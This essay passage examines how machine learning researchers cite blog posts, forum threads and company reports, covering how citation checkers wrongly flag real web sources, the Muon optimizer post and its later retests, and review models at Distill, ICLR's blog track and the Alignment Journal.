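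arXiv's penalty is the most severe. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reported in May that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they hadn't checked a language model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, gave invented references as an example and said that after the ban a peer-reviewed venue would have to accept an author's papers before arXiv did. The account that arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave to CERN Courier (2026) in July was a little milder. Only some authors would face the peer-review condition, and it would typically end after three such papers. CERN Courier also described the change as stricter enforcement of existing policy and not as a new rule.

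Citing an obscure but genuine post shouldn't meet this standard, because a working link shows that the source exists, whether or not an index lists it. But arXiv first uses an algorithm to pick out suspect papers, and it might flag such a citation. CERN Courier doesn't report how the algorithm treats web pages. Authors can appeal, according to Times Higher Education, but if the link is dead and the post was never indexed, they would have little evidence that it existed.

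The conferences rely on people to correct the software. ACL, the main computational linguistics conference, rejected over 100 papers that it had already accepted for 2026, after human experts reviewed every reference that an automated system had flagged. ICLR also rejects papers with invented references. EMNLP, another language-processing conference, has arranged for GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, to check every bibliography entry. GPTZero says the service finds references that "do not exist in academic databases". Senior members of the programme committee then examine the flagged references, and they may reject a paper for any "unverifiable" reference. A real forum post could be missing from those databases, and it could also be judged unverifiable.

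### How often the checks are wrong

The software flags many real references. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five tools on 104 references from three documents, after checking by hand that 71 were sound and 33 were invented or had other serious problems.

| Tool | Where it searches | Sound references flagged, of 71 | Problem references missed, of 33 |
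|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | Three scholarly databases | 34 (48%) | 2 |
| HalluCiteChecker | Local copies of three computing databases | 20 (28%) | 15 |
| Hallucinator | More than eight scholarly databases | 28 (39%) | 4 |
| HalRef | Four scholarly databases | 53 (75%) | 9 |
| RefChecker | Five scholarly databases, and the web for suspicious cases | 36 (51%) | 1 |

Limited coverage can't be the main cause of every error here, because HalluCiteChecker searches few databases and still wrongly flagged the fewest correct references. Badalova and Mayr also blame mistakes in extracting references from PDFs. They don't report how many of the wrongly flagged references were web sources, and the percentages are rough because they come from three documents.

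A larger test gave similar results. The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences* reports that GPTZero's tool wrongly flagged 1,358 of 2,889 genuine references (47%), and the language model GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 1,380. GPTZero says in its technical report that the tool also searches the open web, which should help with blogs and forum posts that are still online. In its own sample of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, GPTZero flagged 90 and confirmed an invented reference in 50. The other 40 would have been wrongly accused if nobody had checked.

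The best evidence on web sources comes from *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026), in which Zhao, Wang and colleagues tried to exclude them. They searched Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, another citation index, for 111 million references from four collections of papers, including arXiv, and found no match for 4.9%. When they inspected the failures, the two most common causes were non-academic sources and titles that the software had misread. They then had a language model remove strings that were unlikely to be academic references, and the unmatched share fell to 2.33%.

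The model therefore classified roughly half of the initial failures as something other than academic references. By comparison, Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.39% of references on arXiv in August 2025 were invented. Without the filter, a checker that flagged every title it couldn't find in the two indexes would probably mislabel several real web sources as invented for each invented paper it caught.

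Badalova and Mayr describe an audit, published in *The Lancet*, of references in biomedical papers. The audit verified only references with a DOI or an equivalent medical identifier, about 97 million out of 126 million, so a blog post without an identifier couldn't be wrongly flagged. In contrast, *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues, 2024) counted a reference suggested by a language model as existing only if its title and authors matched an entry in Semantic Scholar. A real LessWrong post that wasn't in that database would have been counted as invented.

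In their last step, Zhao and colleagues accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, even without a record of the work itself. A famous forum post would pass this test, but an obscure one might not. Invented references can also pass once enough papers have copied them. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them.

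### What counts as an invented reference

A reference can also cause trouble when the source exists but its details are wrong. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), which tests citation checkers, ICLR's definition covers both documents that don't exist and references with "egregiously incorrect bibliographic information", while ACL gives no definition. When *HALLMARK* counted flags on existing papers with wrong details as false positives, 16 of the 20 checkers it compared changed rank. The leading checker's score fell from 0.941 to 0.668, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

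References to forum posts are especially at risk of falling under the broader definition, because they may give a real name where the page shows a username. Citing the username can also look suspicious, because most usernames won't match anyone with a publication record. Zhao and colleagues found that authors named in invented references were 22.2% less likely to have such a match.

In *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a January 2026 post on a statistics blog, Jessica proposes calling a reference hallucinated if the average reader can't work out what it refers to in a reasonable time. This definition would be more lenient toward informal sources, since a citation of a forum post with the wrong author but a working link wouldn't count as hallucinated. She still wants conferences to treat invented references as seriously as invented experimental results.

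*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) began with 464 suspect references in papers on computing education, and a cautious human check confirmed only 30 as invented. The other 434 weren't all correct, but the evidence wasn't strong enough to call them fabricated.

Authors can also check their references themselves with *check-hallucinations*, a small tool for use before submitting to arXiv, though not made by arXiv. It looks up each title in Semantic Scholar and prints the ones it can't find in red. It skips BibTeX entries of type "misc" that give a web address in the "howpublished" field, so a forum post entered that way isn't checked. The same post entered as an "article", like the Anthropic entry, is checked and will appear in red if Semantic Scholar has no record of it.

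An author who sees that warning the night before a deadline may well delete the reference, though no study appears to have counted how often this happens. The omission would look the same as one caused by distrust of the forum, even though the author read, trusted and used the post and removed the reference out of worry about the software.

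## Personal blogs and social media threads: citing a known author

Some web texts become standard references without a DOI or a clean record in any index, and many are by authors readers already know. A reader who can't check a claim may rely on the venue or the author. The grey literature guidelines by Garousi and colleagues have separate scores for the venue (outlet control) and the author (expertise), so a respected author can partly make up for a blog's lack of an editor. How much the author's name matters depends on which claims readers have to accept.

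### An explanation: Olah on LSTM networks

Chris Olah published *Understanding LSTM Networks* on his blog on 27 August 2015. The post begins with a weakness of traditional neural networks, which can't easily use earlier events in a film to classify what is happening now. Recurrent networks have loops that carry information from one step to the next. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network designed to keep that information for longer.

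Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in a 1997 paper, so researchers who use one will normally cite them, and have reason to cite Olah only for his explanation or diagrams. The programming tutorial *minimal character based lstm implementation* attributes the architecture to the 1997 paper and recommends Olah's post for its "particularly nice diagrams". Stanford University also hosts a copy of the post as course material. Neither use would add to a citation count, since tutorials and course readings aren't papers.

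Readers don't need to trust the author much to use an explanation, because they can check it against the original paper or working code. The post may also have helped build the author's reputation. Olah was early in his career in 2015 and only later helped found Distill and Anthropic, so his name is better known to people who cite the post today than it was when he wrote it.

ML Anthology, an index of machine learning literature, has a BibTeX entry for Olah's post. The entry labels it "Blog post" but gives the index's own page as the address. If an author copies the entry, a count by web address, like the earlier one for the interpretability review, would not include the reference among personal blogs.

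### An argument: Sutton on computation

Reputation matters more for *The Bitter Lesson*, a very short essay that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, posted on his own website on 13 March 2019. He argues that 70 years of AI research favour general methods that use computation over methods that build in human knowledge. Researchers, he says, usually work as if their computation were fixed, which would make adding human knowledge one of the only ways to improve a system. But the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, so the general methods win over a period slightly longer than a typical project.

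The essay interprets history and reports no new experiment. A reader who knows only part of that history has to take some of it on Sutton's word, and his long career makes that easier. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week with *A Better Lesson* (2019), which opens by noting how well known Sutton is. A stranger who posted the same essay would probably not have received a public reply from someone like Brooks so quickly, if at all. So an author's standing affects whether people find a text as well as whether they believe it.

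The Wikipedia article *Bitter lesson* describes two papers that compare Sutton's essay with their own evidence. One examined 20 years of proceedings from CVPR, a large computer vision conference, and concluded that the field shows "a strong adherence to the core principles" of the essay. The other, *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, found that general techniques for stabilising training significantly outperformed improvements specific to reinforcement learning, which it noted was consistent with Sutton's argument.

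Both papers treat the essay as a hypothesis and test it with their own data. They would have had to cite it even if they had found the opposite, so the citations show that the idea was influential but give little evidence of how much the authors trusted it. The CVPR result is also weaker support than it sounds, because a field can follow a wrong principle.

### A new method: Jordan on the Muon optimizer

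Training a neural network means adjusting its weights in many small steps, and an optimizer is the rule that computes each step from a batch of data. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for large language models. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed a replacement in *Muon*, a post on Keller Jordan's personal website. *EnergyCal* (2026), a later paper on Muon-type optimizers, cites the post with the date 8 December 2024.

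Muon keeps a running average of the gradients for each weight matrix. Any matrix M can be written as USVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and S contains the strength of each direction, known as its singular value. A few strong directions usually dominate. Muon replaces M with something close to UVᵀ, which gives every direction roughly the same strength. An exact calculation would be too slow, so Muon first scales the matrix to keep every singular value at or below 1, and then applies this formula five times:

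X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

Each round changes a singular value s to as + bs³ + cs⁵. Jordan tuned the coefficients to a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315. With these, a singular value of 0.01 rises to about 0.70 after five rounds. With the post's simpler baseline coefficients, 2, −1.5 and 0.5, it reaches only about 0.31. Readers can check both results with a calculator, without relying on Jordan's reputation.

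It is much harder to confirm that Muon trains better models than AdamW. Jordan complains in the post that the literature is full of optimizers that beat a badly tuned AdamW in a paper but that nobody adopted. His own evidence comes mainly from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy in the shortest time. Switching from AdamW to Muon set a new record on 15 October 2024 and improved training speed by 35%. Seven researchers set the next 12 records, all using Muon.

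A step of AdamW takes less time than a step of Muon, so if better tuning could make AdamW learn as much per step, someone could have taken the record by switching back. Jordan therefore tells readers that "you actually don't need to trust me". They only have to believe that some people know how to tune AdamW and would like to hold the record. In 2025 he wrote on X that he hadn't produced a proper paper because he saw no relationship between publishing good-looking results about an optimizer and whether the optimizer works.

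This is a reasonable substitute for peer review, but it covers only the task in the competition. Jordan's post leaves three questions open: whether Muon would scale to training models with more than 20 billion parameters on more than a trillion tokens of text, whether its calculations could be spread across a large cluster, and whether it would help after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training.

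### What later researchers tested and what they took

Within three months, Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, tested Muon at a larger scale. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) credit Muon with "strong results in training small-scale language models" but say that its scalability "has not been proven". They added weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, and adjusted the size of the updates. They then trained a model with 16 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

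Another company, Essential AI, used the post's coefficients in *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025), which cites Jordan and colleagues for "well-tuned hyperparameters" and compares Muon with AdamW on models of up to 4 billion parameters. At each of three model sizes, AdamW needed about 2 billion more tokens than Muon to reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) also copies the coefficients, and its own comparison favours Muon by a wide margin.

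In the most careful retest, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues at Stanford (2025) tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately at each of several model sizes. They found that researchers had often compared new optimizers with a poorly tuned version of AdamW, which could be made twice as fast by changing only its learning rate. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), reports a similarly small advantage for Muon with weight decay in the larger models.

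| Work | Model size | Reported advantage of Muon over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan and colleagues | 124 million parameters | 1.35 times as fast |
| Jordan and colleagues | 1.5 billion | 10 hours instead of 13.3, or 1.33 times as fast |
| Liu and colleagues | Several | About 2 times the computational efficiency |
| *Muon: Training and Trade-offs* | Several | Same loss with 48–52% of the computation |
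| Wen and colleagues | About 0.1 billion | 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast |
| Wen and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 1.1 times as fast |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers II* | 1.2 billion | About 1.1 times as fast |

The comparison is rough because some of these works measure time, some computation and some the number of tokens. Still, the blog post's figure for small models agrees with the Stanford retest, while the two preprints that report a factor of about 2 are well above it. The post's figure for 1.5 billion parameters looks too high, though it came from a short training run. A reader who trusted the preprints more because they were preprints would have had a worse estimate for small models. Wen and colleagues attribute the claim of a 2× speedup to both Jordan's post and the Moonshot preprint, although Jordan never claims that much in the post.

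The evidence on Muon is also mixed. Wen and colleagues discuss a concurrent study in which two other optimizers beat it, and they suspect that the study's smaller batches explain most of the disagreement.

Later researchers have also revisited the other parts of the post. Jordan only speculated about why equalising the directions helps, and Shumaylov, Da Costa and colleagues (2026), in *Muon is Not That Special*, argue that giving the directions random or inverted strengths works just as well. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) addresses the question of what happens after pretraining, and its main result is that the better optimizer for fine-tuning depends on how much data the model was pretrained on.

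By then large companies were using the method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on 33 trillion tokens. DeepSeek says it uses Muon for most of the model "due to its faster convergence and improved training stability", and cites both Jordan's post and the Moonshot preprint. It applies Jordan's tuned coefficients for eight rounds, then his simple baseline coefficients for two more, which bring the singular values very close to 1. A PyTorch page lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 as other large models trained with Muon or a variant, and repeats the post's speed figures without retesting them.

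Researchers therefore mostly took the definition and the settings from the post and measured the benefit themselves. They also kept citing the post after the Moonshot preprint came out, because the preprint reported additions to the method, not the original work. *MeqMuon* (2026) makes this distinction in its background section, where it credits the basic method to Jordan and colleagues and the weight decay and scaling to Liu and colleagues.

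### How the references to Muon are written

The references are inconsistent. *EnergyCal* gives the post's address and exact date, while *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) gives the address and calls the post a "Technical note". *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) prints the address where a journal's name would go, followed by "6(3):4", which looks like a volume, issue and page, although no such journal exists.

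DeepSeek's version has no URL and ends with "Cited on, page 10, 2024". Some LaTeX templates print "Cited on page 10" after a bibliography entry to show where the paper mentions it. Software probably extracted the phrase from another paper's bibliography and recorded it as a journal name, and DeepSeek's paper then copied the result.

This happened even though the post and Jordan's code repository each provide a BibTeX entry. The two entries themselves spell one co-author's name differently (Franz Cesista and Franz Cecista) and put the two parts of Jiacheng You's name in opposite orders.

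DeepSeek's researchers seem not to have thought about the venue when they cited a blog post for Muon. If they had worried about how it would look in their bibliography, they would presumably have checked the entry. By 2026 Muon was so familiar that readers knew from the name alone what the reference was for.

### Threads as records of a name, a date or an example

A thread has less room for evidence than a blog post, so researchers would presumably cite it for something that a few sentences can establish. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, introduced the phrase "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025 for programming in which people accept a language model's code without really reading it. A citation of that post credits him with the phrase, but it isn't evidence of how good the resulting software is, despite his standing.

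Prompt injection is an attack in which text supplied to a language model overrides the developer's instructions. Riley Goodside showed examples on Twitter in September 2022, and Simon Willison proposed the name on his blog the same month. Willison's post is therefore the source to cite for the name, and Goodside's thread is the source for the well-known demonstration. A screenshot of a successful attack shows that it worked at least once, but a claim that most models are vulnerable needs a systematic test.

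The Muon post provides a small check on this pattern, because its reference list includes three posts on X:

- Jordan's own announcement of the optimizer, dated 4 October 2024. He links to an archived copy, which will survive even if someone deletes the original. The post serves as a record of priority.
- A post by the researcher Rohan Anil about "Shampoo with no accumulation". Shampoo is an older optimizer, and Jordan cites Anil for the description of Muon without its running average as a version of Shampoo.
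- An earlier post by Anil, headed "Just some fun linear algebra". Jordan cites it as a second source for the algebra that connects the two optimizers, after a preprint by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse.

The last of these is a partial exception because it supports a general mathematical result, but the Muon post includes the derivation line by line, so readers don't have to rely on Anil or X. Jordan also credits Bernstein with posting theories about a closely related method on X for several months beforehand, which again concerns priority. He cites no thread as his main evidence that Muon works.

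Three references in one blog post are too few to show how machine learning papers use threads. They also come from an author who spends a lot of time on X and is more willing than most to cite it.

### Known names and usernames on the forums

Several forum authors have standing similar to Sutton's. Paul Christiano, whose posts the interpretability review cites, helped develop methods for training models from human feedback. Neel Nanda led interpretability research at Google DeepMind. A reader who knows of these researchers has little reason to trust their work less on a forum than on a personal blog.

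Other forum authors are known only by a username, which many readers will find less reassuring. Machine learning also has pseudonymous contributors outside the forums. The Muon post cites the NanoGPT speedrun's code, and the reference lists "@Grad62304977" and "@fernbear.bsky.social" among its authors. Readers can run the code, so they don't need to know who these people are. Similarly, researchers can apply nostalgebraist's logit lens to a model and look at the output. A pseudonymous author can also build a reputation over many years of posts.

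A text is in the weakest position if it makes an argument that readers can't easily check, under a name they don't know, on a site without an editor. Forums have many such texts. If researchers cite *The Bitter Lesson* far more often than an equally good forum essay by someone they have never heard of, at least part of the gap, and possibly all of it, is due to who wrote each one.

### Cases chosen because they succeeded

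These texts serve as examples because they are already well known. They show that researchers will cite a blog post or a thread, even in a report on one of the largest models ever described publicly, but not how often this happens. For every post like Jordan's there may be hundreds of good ones that nobody cites, and a list of famous posts leaves them out.

Looking only at famous posts also makes it hard to tell how much a known name helps. Suppose well-known researchers write 50 posts and unknown ones write 5,000, and five from each group become famous. The success rate is 10% for the well-known researchers and 0.1% for the others, but the list of famous posts is split evenly, so reputation looks irrelevant. Even the hundredfold difference in success rates wouldn't measure the effect of reputation alone, because experienced researchers probably write better posts on average.

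Mark Tuddenham and colleagues proposed an optimizer similar to Muon in a 2022 preprint, which according to Jordan nobody had cited before his post. He suggests that this was because ordinary methods beat the optimizer in the preprint's own experiments. David Carlson and colleagues had published related methods in 2015, partly at a conference, but Jordan added them to his post only in July 2025, seven months after it appeared. Both groups used a slower calculation than Muon's and handled momentum differently or not at all, so their methods differed from Muon in quality as well as in where they were published. Still, formal publication didn't guarantee that people working on the same idea would find the earlier work.

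A less biased study could start with every optimizer proposed in a given period and follow them all. Wen and colleagues list ten that were claimed to be between 1.4 and 3 times as fast as AdamW. In 2025, the only notable adoption they knew of in a large training run was Kimi K2's use of a Muon variant. Muon was also the only optimizer on the list that began as a blog post, while the other nine had papers. This single success doesn't show that blogs are better places to publish, since it could easily be due to the method. The list also leaves out any optimizer that appeared on an obscure blog and never attracted enough attention to be included.

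To isolate the effect of reputation on citations, one could look at posts that people wrote before they became well known. The text stays the same while the author's standing rises, so a later jump in citations would be some evidence that the name matters. Olah's post is a possible but poor candidate, because researchers largely moved from LSTMs to transformers in the same years and had less reason to cite any explanation of LSTMs.

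## Distill, company posts and forum votes: who checks the text

Readers may trust a text by an author they have never heard of if they believe that someone competent has checked it. Distill sent articles to outside reviewers, companies mostly rely on their own staff, and forums rely on whoever reads and votes. If checking made authors much more willing to cite a text, Distill articles should be cited clearly more often than company posts and forum posts on the same subjects.

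### Peer review at Distill

Distill began informally in 2016 and launched as a journal in 2017. An editor decided whether a submission suited the journal and then sent it to outside experts. Distill estimated that the two steps would take at most about four months, depending on how quickly authors responded. The reviewers judged the writing and design as well as the science, and checked that an article's general claims matched its results. They worked in the issue tracker on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and their reviews became public when the article came out. Readers could raise further problems there at any time. If an author did nothing about a serious problem, the journal could display it in the article's margin.

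Distill's earliest articles got only an informal review, and the journal could publish editorials, commentary and invited pieces without peer review, as long as it labelled them.

In August 2018, Distill (2018) reported an average of 23 Google Scholar citations per paper. By that measure it would have been in the top 2% of the journals in Journal Citation Reports, a commercial ranking. The editors called this a somewhat unfair comparison, because a journal that publishes very little can more easily limit itself to influential work. Distill had 12 papers at the time, with about 276 citations in all, so one popular article could have raised the average a lot. If one had 150, the other 11 would have averaged about 11. Google Scholar also counts citations from preprints and theses, which the commercial ranking mostly leaves out. The average can't show what peer review contributed, because nobody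 knows how many citations the same papers would have received on their authors' own blogs.

Distill also refused articles that were substantially the same as something published elsewhere, partly because it didn't want people to see it as a home for blog posts that accompany arXiv papers. This rule had nothing to do with checking, but it probably helped the journal's citation counts, because researchers who wanted to cite the work usually had no other version to cite.

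Readers did some checking of their own. Several articles came with notebooks, which let a reader rerun or change an experiment in the browser. By August 2018 more than 6,000 readers had opened one, about 3% of the people who had viewed those articles. Opening a notebook doesn't mean reproducing a result, but even if only one in 50 of these readers did so, that would be 120 people, or an average of at least ten for each of Distill's 12 papers. A journal usually asks two to four reviewers to read each paper.

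### Why the editors stopped

In July 2021, Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus, which has since become indefinite. The editors had founded the journal expecting it to give web articles the standing of real publications, so that their authors could earn academic credit, but after four years they no longer believed this. They thought that more liberal institutions take a high-quality article seriously wherever it appears, and that more conservative ones don't, even when it appears in a journal like Distill. They also thought that the main obstacles to writing such articles were the effort and the rare combination of scientific and design skills required, more than the lack of a venue.

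The editors gave no data for this judgement. They were tired volunteers explaining why they were stopping, which may have made a journal's benefits look smaller to them. But they were also admitting that the idea behind years of their work had been wrong, which people seldom do lightly. I would be more cautious about the word "institutions", which presumably means the universities and other employers that hire and promote researchers. A hiring committee can ignore an article that hundreds of papers cite, so the editors could be right about academic credit even if journal status has a large effect on citation.

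In 2018, Distill's editors were spending 20 to 80 hours mentoring contributors on each article, and the same editor then had to accept or reject it. A temporary outside editor handled articles written by the editors themselves, but critics still took these as a sign of corruption, and Distill held back several that it thought readers would value. Citing authors seem to have minded less, as interpretability papers routinely cite the articles on feature visualisation and circuits co-written by Chris Olah, one of the editors.

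Distill's editors also came to doubt peer review's ability to catch errors. When they published a community discussion of a much-debated paper, they found that reviewers put in "orders of magnitude more energy" if they thought a review mattered. For most papers, the editors recommended that authors ask colleagues for comments and then self-publish.

### Transformer Circuits

Olah followed this advice at Anthropic, where his team published the first article on its own site, Transformer Circuits, in December 2021. The site kept much of Distill's style, including long web articles with interactive figures and a BibTeX entry at the end, but it has no independent editor who can reject articles.

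Some outside checking continued through invited comments. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) ends with comments from researchers outside the team, including reports from people who had reproduced some of the results. A successful replication is better evidence than a reviewer's approval, since reviewers rarely rerun experiments. But Anthropic chose whom to invite, which makes this a weaker check.

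The site also publishes short research updates and asks readers to treat them like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The Alignment Forum's rule of thumb for what is worth posting is almost the same. Papers still cite these updates, for example as the source for Anthropic's current recipe for training sparse autoencoders. Comparing how often papers cite the updates and forum posts of the same length, year and subject would be a good test of whether a company's name attracts citations, because neither kind of text is presented as finished or reviewed.

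The interpretability review's reference list has ten entries from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site and nine from the journal Distill. The two overlap heavily in authors, subjects and format, and the main difference in checking is that Distill had formal peer review. If review mattered a great deal to the people who wrote the list, it should have fewer entries from Transformer Circuits than from Distill. Losing the journal does not seem to have reduced citations to this kind of work, but one list can't settle the question, especially as Anthropic's articles are newer and concern language models, which most of the subfield now studies.

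### The ICLR blog post track

In *Blog Posts as Conference Contributions*, Bubeck, Dobre and colleagues drew the opposite lesson, arguing that Distill had limited adoption because it had no link to a big conference. They proposed that ICLR review and publish blog posts itself, and expected "the conference's stamp" to make the posts more visible and credible. They were promoting their own plan and, like Distill's editors, offered no measurements.

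ICLR's blog post track began in 2022. Under the original plan, each post would discuss a paper that ICLR had already published, and nobody could write about their own work or their institution's. Authors removed their names before submitting, so reviewers wouldn't know whether a student or a famous researcher had written the post. Bubeck and colleagues accepted only simple formatting, to avoid the 100 hours or more that a Distill article often took.

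By 2026, ICLR's *Call For Blogposts* had looser rules. It invited new perspectives on existing methods, analyses of AI's effects on society, and research ideas that hadn't worked. Authors could now write about the work of people close to them if they declared the connection, and reviewers would judge whether the post was critical enough. Authors still couldn't use a post to advertise their own or their lab's past publications. Accepted authors could present a poster at the main conference.

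The track's category for failed ideas overlaps with what researchers post on forums. Google DeepMind's discouraging notes on sparse autoencoders might have suited it, but a forum would have published them the same day. The track has one deadline a year, and submitters for 2026 waited from 7 December to 21 February for a decision.

ICLR's blog posts could help separate the effect of review from the effect of content, because many offer a new view of published work and few introduce a method. Papers that use a method normally cite the original work, however careful the blog post about it, so a low citation count for the track would not show that review is useless. The fairest comparison would be with unreviewed explanations of the same papers on personal blogs. A more demanding study would compare submissions that ICLR narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected, if enough of the rejected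 posts were published elsewhere.

### Company posts as the only record

A well-produced company post can look as if it has been carefully checked. Bubeck and colleagues pointed out that large companies have teams of designers and writers to polish their blogs. These teams improve the presentation, but they don't replace a reviewer from outside the company. The company also decides which results to publish, and it benefits if readers are impressed. A company's announcement of its own model would break the ICLR track's rule against advertising, regardless of the quality of the science.

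Researchers still cite company posts, often because no conference or journal version exists. OpenAI released its report on GPT-2, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), as a PDF on its own site, and it never appeared at a conference. Many papers cite it as "OpenAI blog, 1(8):9", although the blog has no volumes, issues or page numbers. Papers later cited Jordan's Muon post with similar details, and both texts became standard references without being published in a journal.

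OpenAI held back the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters, until November 2019 because it was worried about misuse. Outsiders couldn't test the model for about nine months, but papers cited OpenAI's report on it anyway. Once the weights were public, anyone could check how well the model performed. OpenAI never released the training text, so the report is still the source to cite for how the model was built.

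DeepSeek's 2026 report on its V4 model raises the same difficulty at a larger scale. If a company releases a model's weights, outsiders can count the parameters, but they have to take the company's word for the amount of training text. They also have to take DeepSeek's word that Muon made training more stable, since hardly anyone could afford to repeat the run with AdamW. Citing the report for either claim identifies DeepSeek as the party that knows, without showing that the citing author has much confidence in DeepSeek.

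Readers can take far less on trust with some company research. In September 2025 Thinking Machines, an AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He and colleagues. A language model set to choose the most likely next word every time should give the same answer to the same prompt, but in practice its answers vary. The post traces this to servers processing several users' requests together. The size of the group changes the order in which the computer adds numbers, which changes the rounding, and a tiny difference can eventually make the model choose another word. The team ran one prompt 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. After they replaced the operations that depended on group size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

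Thinking Machines released the code, so other engineers can repeat the test. The suggested BibTeX entry lists the company's own blog, "Thinking Machines Lab: Connectionism", as the journal and includes a DOI. This makes the post look more formal than the GPT-2 report, although neither had outside review.

The first full *International AI Safety Report*, from January 2025, alerted readers to company sources by putting an asterisk on references published by an AI company and on preprints with at least half of their authors at for-profit AI companies. Conference papers by the same authors got no asterisk, so the rule treats peer review as a partial remedy for a conflict of interest. The report has no separate mark for blogs or forums. Google DeepMind's notes on LessWrong would be hard to classify, because the company's staff wrote them but the company didn't publish them on its own site.

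### What forum votes measure

OpenAI used Reddit votes as a rough filter when it built GPT-2's training text. It collected web pages linked from posts with a score of at least 3, assuming that someone had found these pages interesting, educational or funny. This is good enough for discarding junk, but it doesn't test whether a page is correct.

LessWrong's votes are more selective. A vote from an established user counts for more than a newcomer's, and the Alignment Forum keeps a separate score based on its own members' votes. But the score doesn't show why people voted. Readers may approve of a post because they checked its proof, or because they liked the conclusion and were glad somebody had written it down. *The Alignment Journal* (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026), a LessWrong post announcing that the new journal was open for submissions, reached a score of 89 before it had any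 comments. That is a reasonable sign that readers welcomed the journal, but it isn't evidence that anyone examined its plans.

Another weakness of votes is that most come in the first days, before anyone could have tried to reproduce an experiment. LessWrong partly addresses this with an annual review that picks the posts that have held up best over time, according to a comment under the announcement of the first ILIAD conference, a meeting on the mathematics of alignment. Posts from 2024 became eligible at the end of 2025, and about 50 winners get a prominent place on the site. The commenter only hoped that the review judges lasting value better than the ordinary score. Researchers outside the forums are unlikely to know about the review, so it probably does little for a post's standing in a reference list.

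Comments can be much more informative than votes, and sometimes amount to a detailed expert review, but nobody has to write one. According to the Alignment Journal's plan of April 2026, feedback on both forum posts and preprints is uneven and hard for outsiders to read, and often only the most popular work gets deep review by experts. Since these problems affect both, they are not a reason to trust forums less than arXiv. The plan also describes reviewers at machine learning conferences as rushed and weakly motivated, and says that traditional journals often lack expertise in the alignment literature.

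The Alignment Forum also restricts posting to members, who have some standing in the field. This restriction screens people rather than their posts, so members can still post mistaken arguments.

### The Proceedings of ILIAD

The organisers of the ILIAD conferences wanted something between the forum and academia. According to Proceedings of ILIAD, some academics say alignment work is sloppy and neglects earlier literature, while some alignment researchers find academia slow and unwilling to confront the hard problems. The organisers saw substantial truth in many of these criticisms.

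Their first issue took more than eight months and contained nine workshop papers from the 2024 conference, which had about 120 participants. The organisers randomly assigned each person who submitted a paper two other papers to review, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. This was formal peer review, but a good comment thread under a forum post may well have been a better check, because the people most interested in the subject choose to comment.

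For the second issue, linked to the August 2025 conference, the organisers aimed for two months or less and offered to pay reviewers. A useful review would earn about $200 and an excellent one about $400, and a reviewer who summarised the discussion for readers would earn another $100. The cost was about $850 per paper. Papers would appear in Google Scholar, and authors could also publish them elsewhere. By April 2026 the editors had accepted papers and published examples of the summaries, but hadn't yet paid the reviewers.

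ILIAD's announcement of a third conference, for August 2026, doesn't mention proceedings. The organisers had said in 2025 that they might start a journal if the second issue went well, and the Alignment Journal, which ILIAD helped to launch, appears to be that journal.

### The Alignment Journal

The journal also pays reviewers. One scale proposed in the April plan starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles this for an excellent review, and adds $100 for each week before a four-week deadline and $300 for writing the public summary. An excellent review of a 20-page paper, submitted two weeks early with the summary, would earn $1,500. The editors consider about $3,000 per paper reasonable, since a typical research paper in the United States costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce. They admit that payment could create conflicts of interest or look untrustworthy to other academics.

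The public summary, or reviewer abstract, is the more interesting idea for anyone deciding whether to cite a paper. Readers usually learn only that the reviewers accepted a paper, but a reviewer abstract also explains what they thought was weak, which a vote total can't do. One from the 2025 conference calls a result on random neural networks "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. In another, the philosopher Daniel Herrmann warns that a paper's theorems depend on strong assumptions and that readers who expect new mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. Authors can withdraw a paper if they can't accept the wording, so the harshest summaries may never appear.

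Forum writers can't simply submit a post to the Alignment Journal. The rules it set out in September 2026 require a version on arXiv or one of four other preprint servers, unless the servers don't accept that type of paper. The journal therefore checks papers and leaves the forum post unchanged. Authors also can't publish the same work in another journal or conference.

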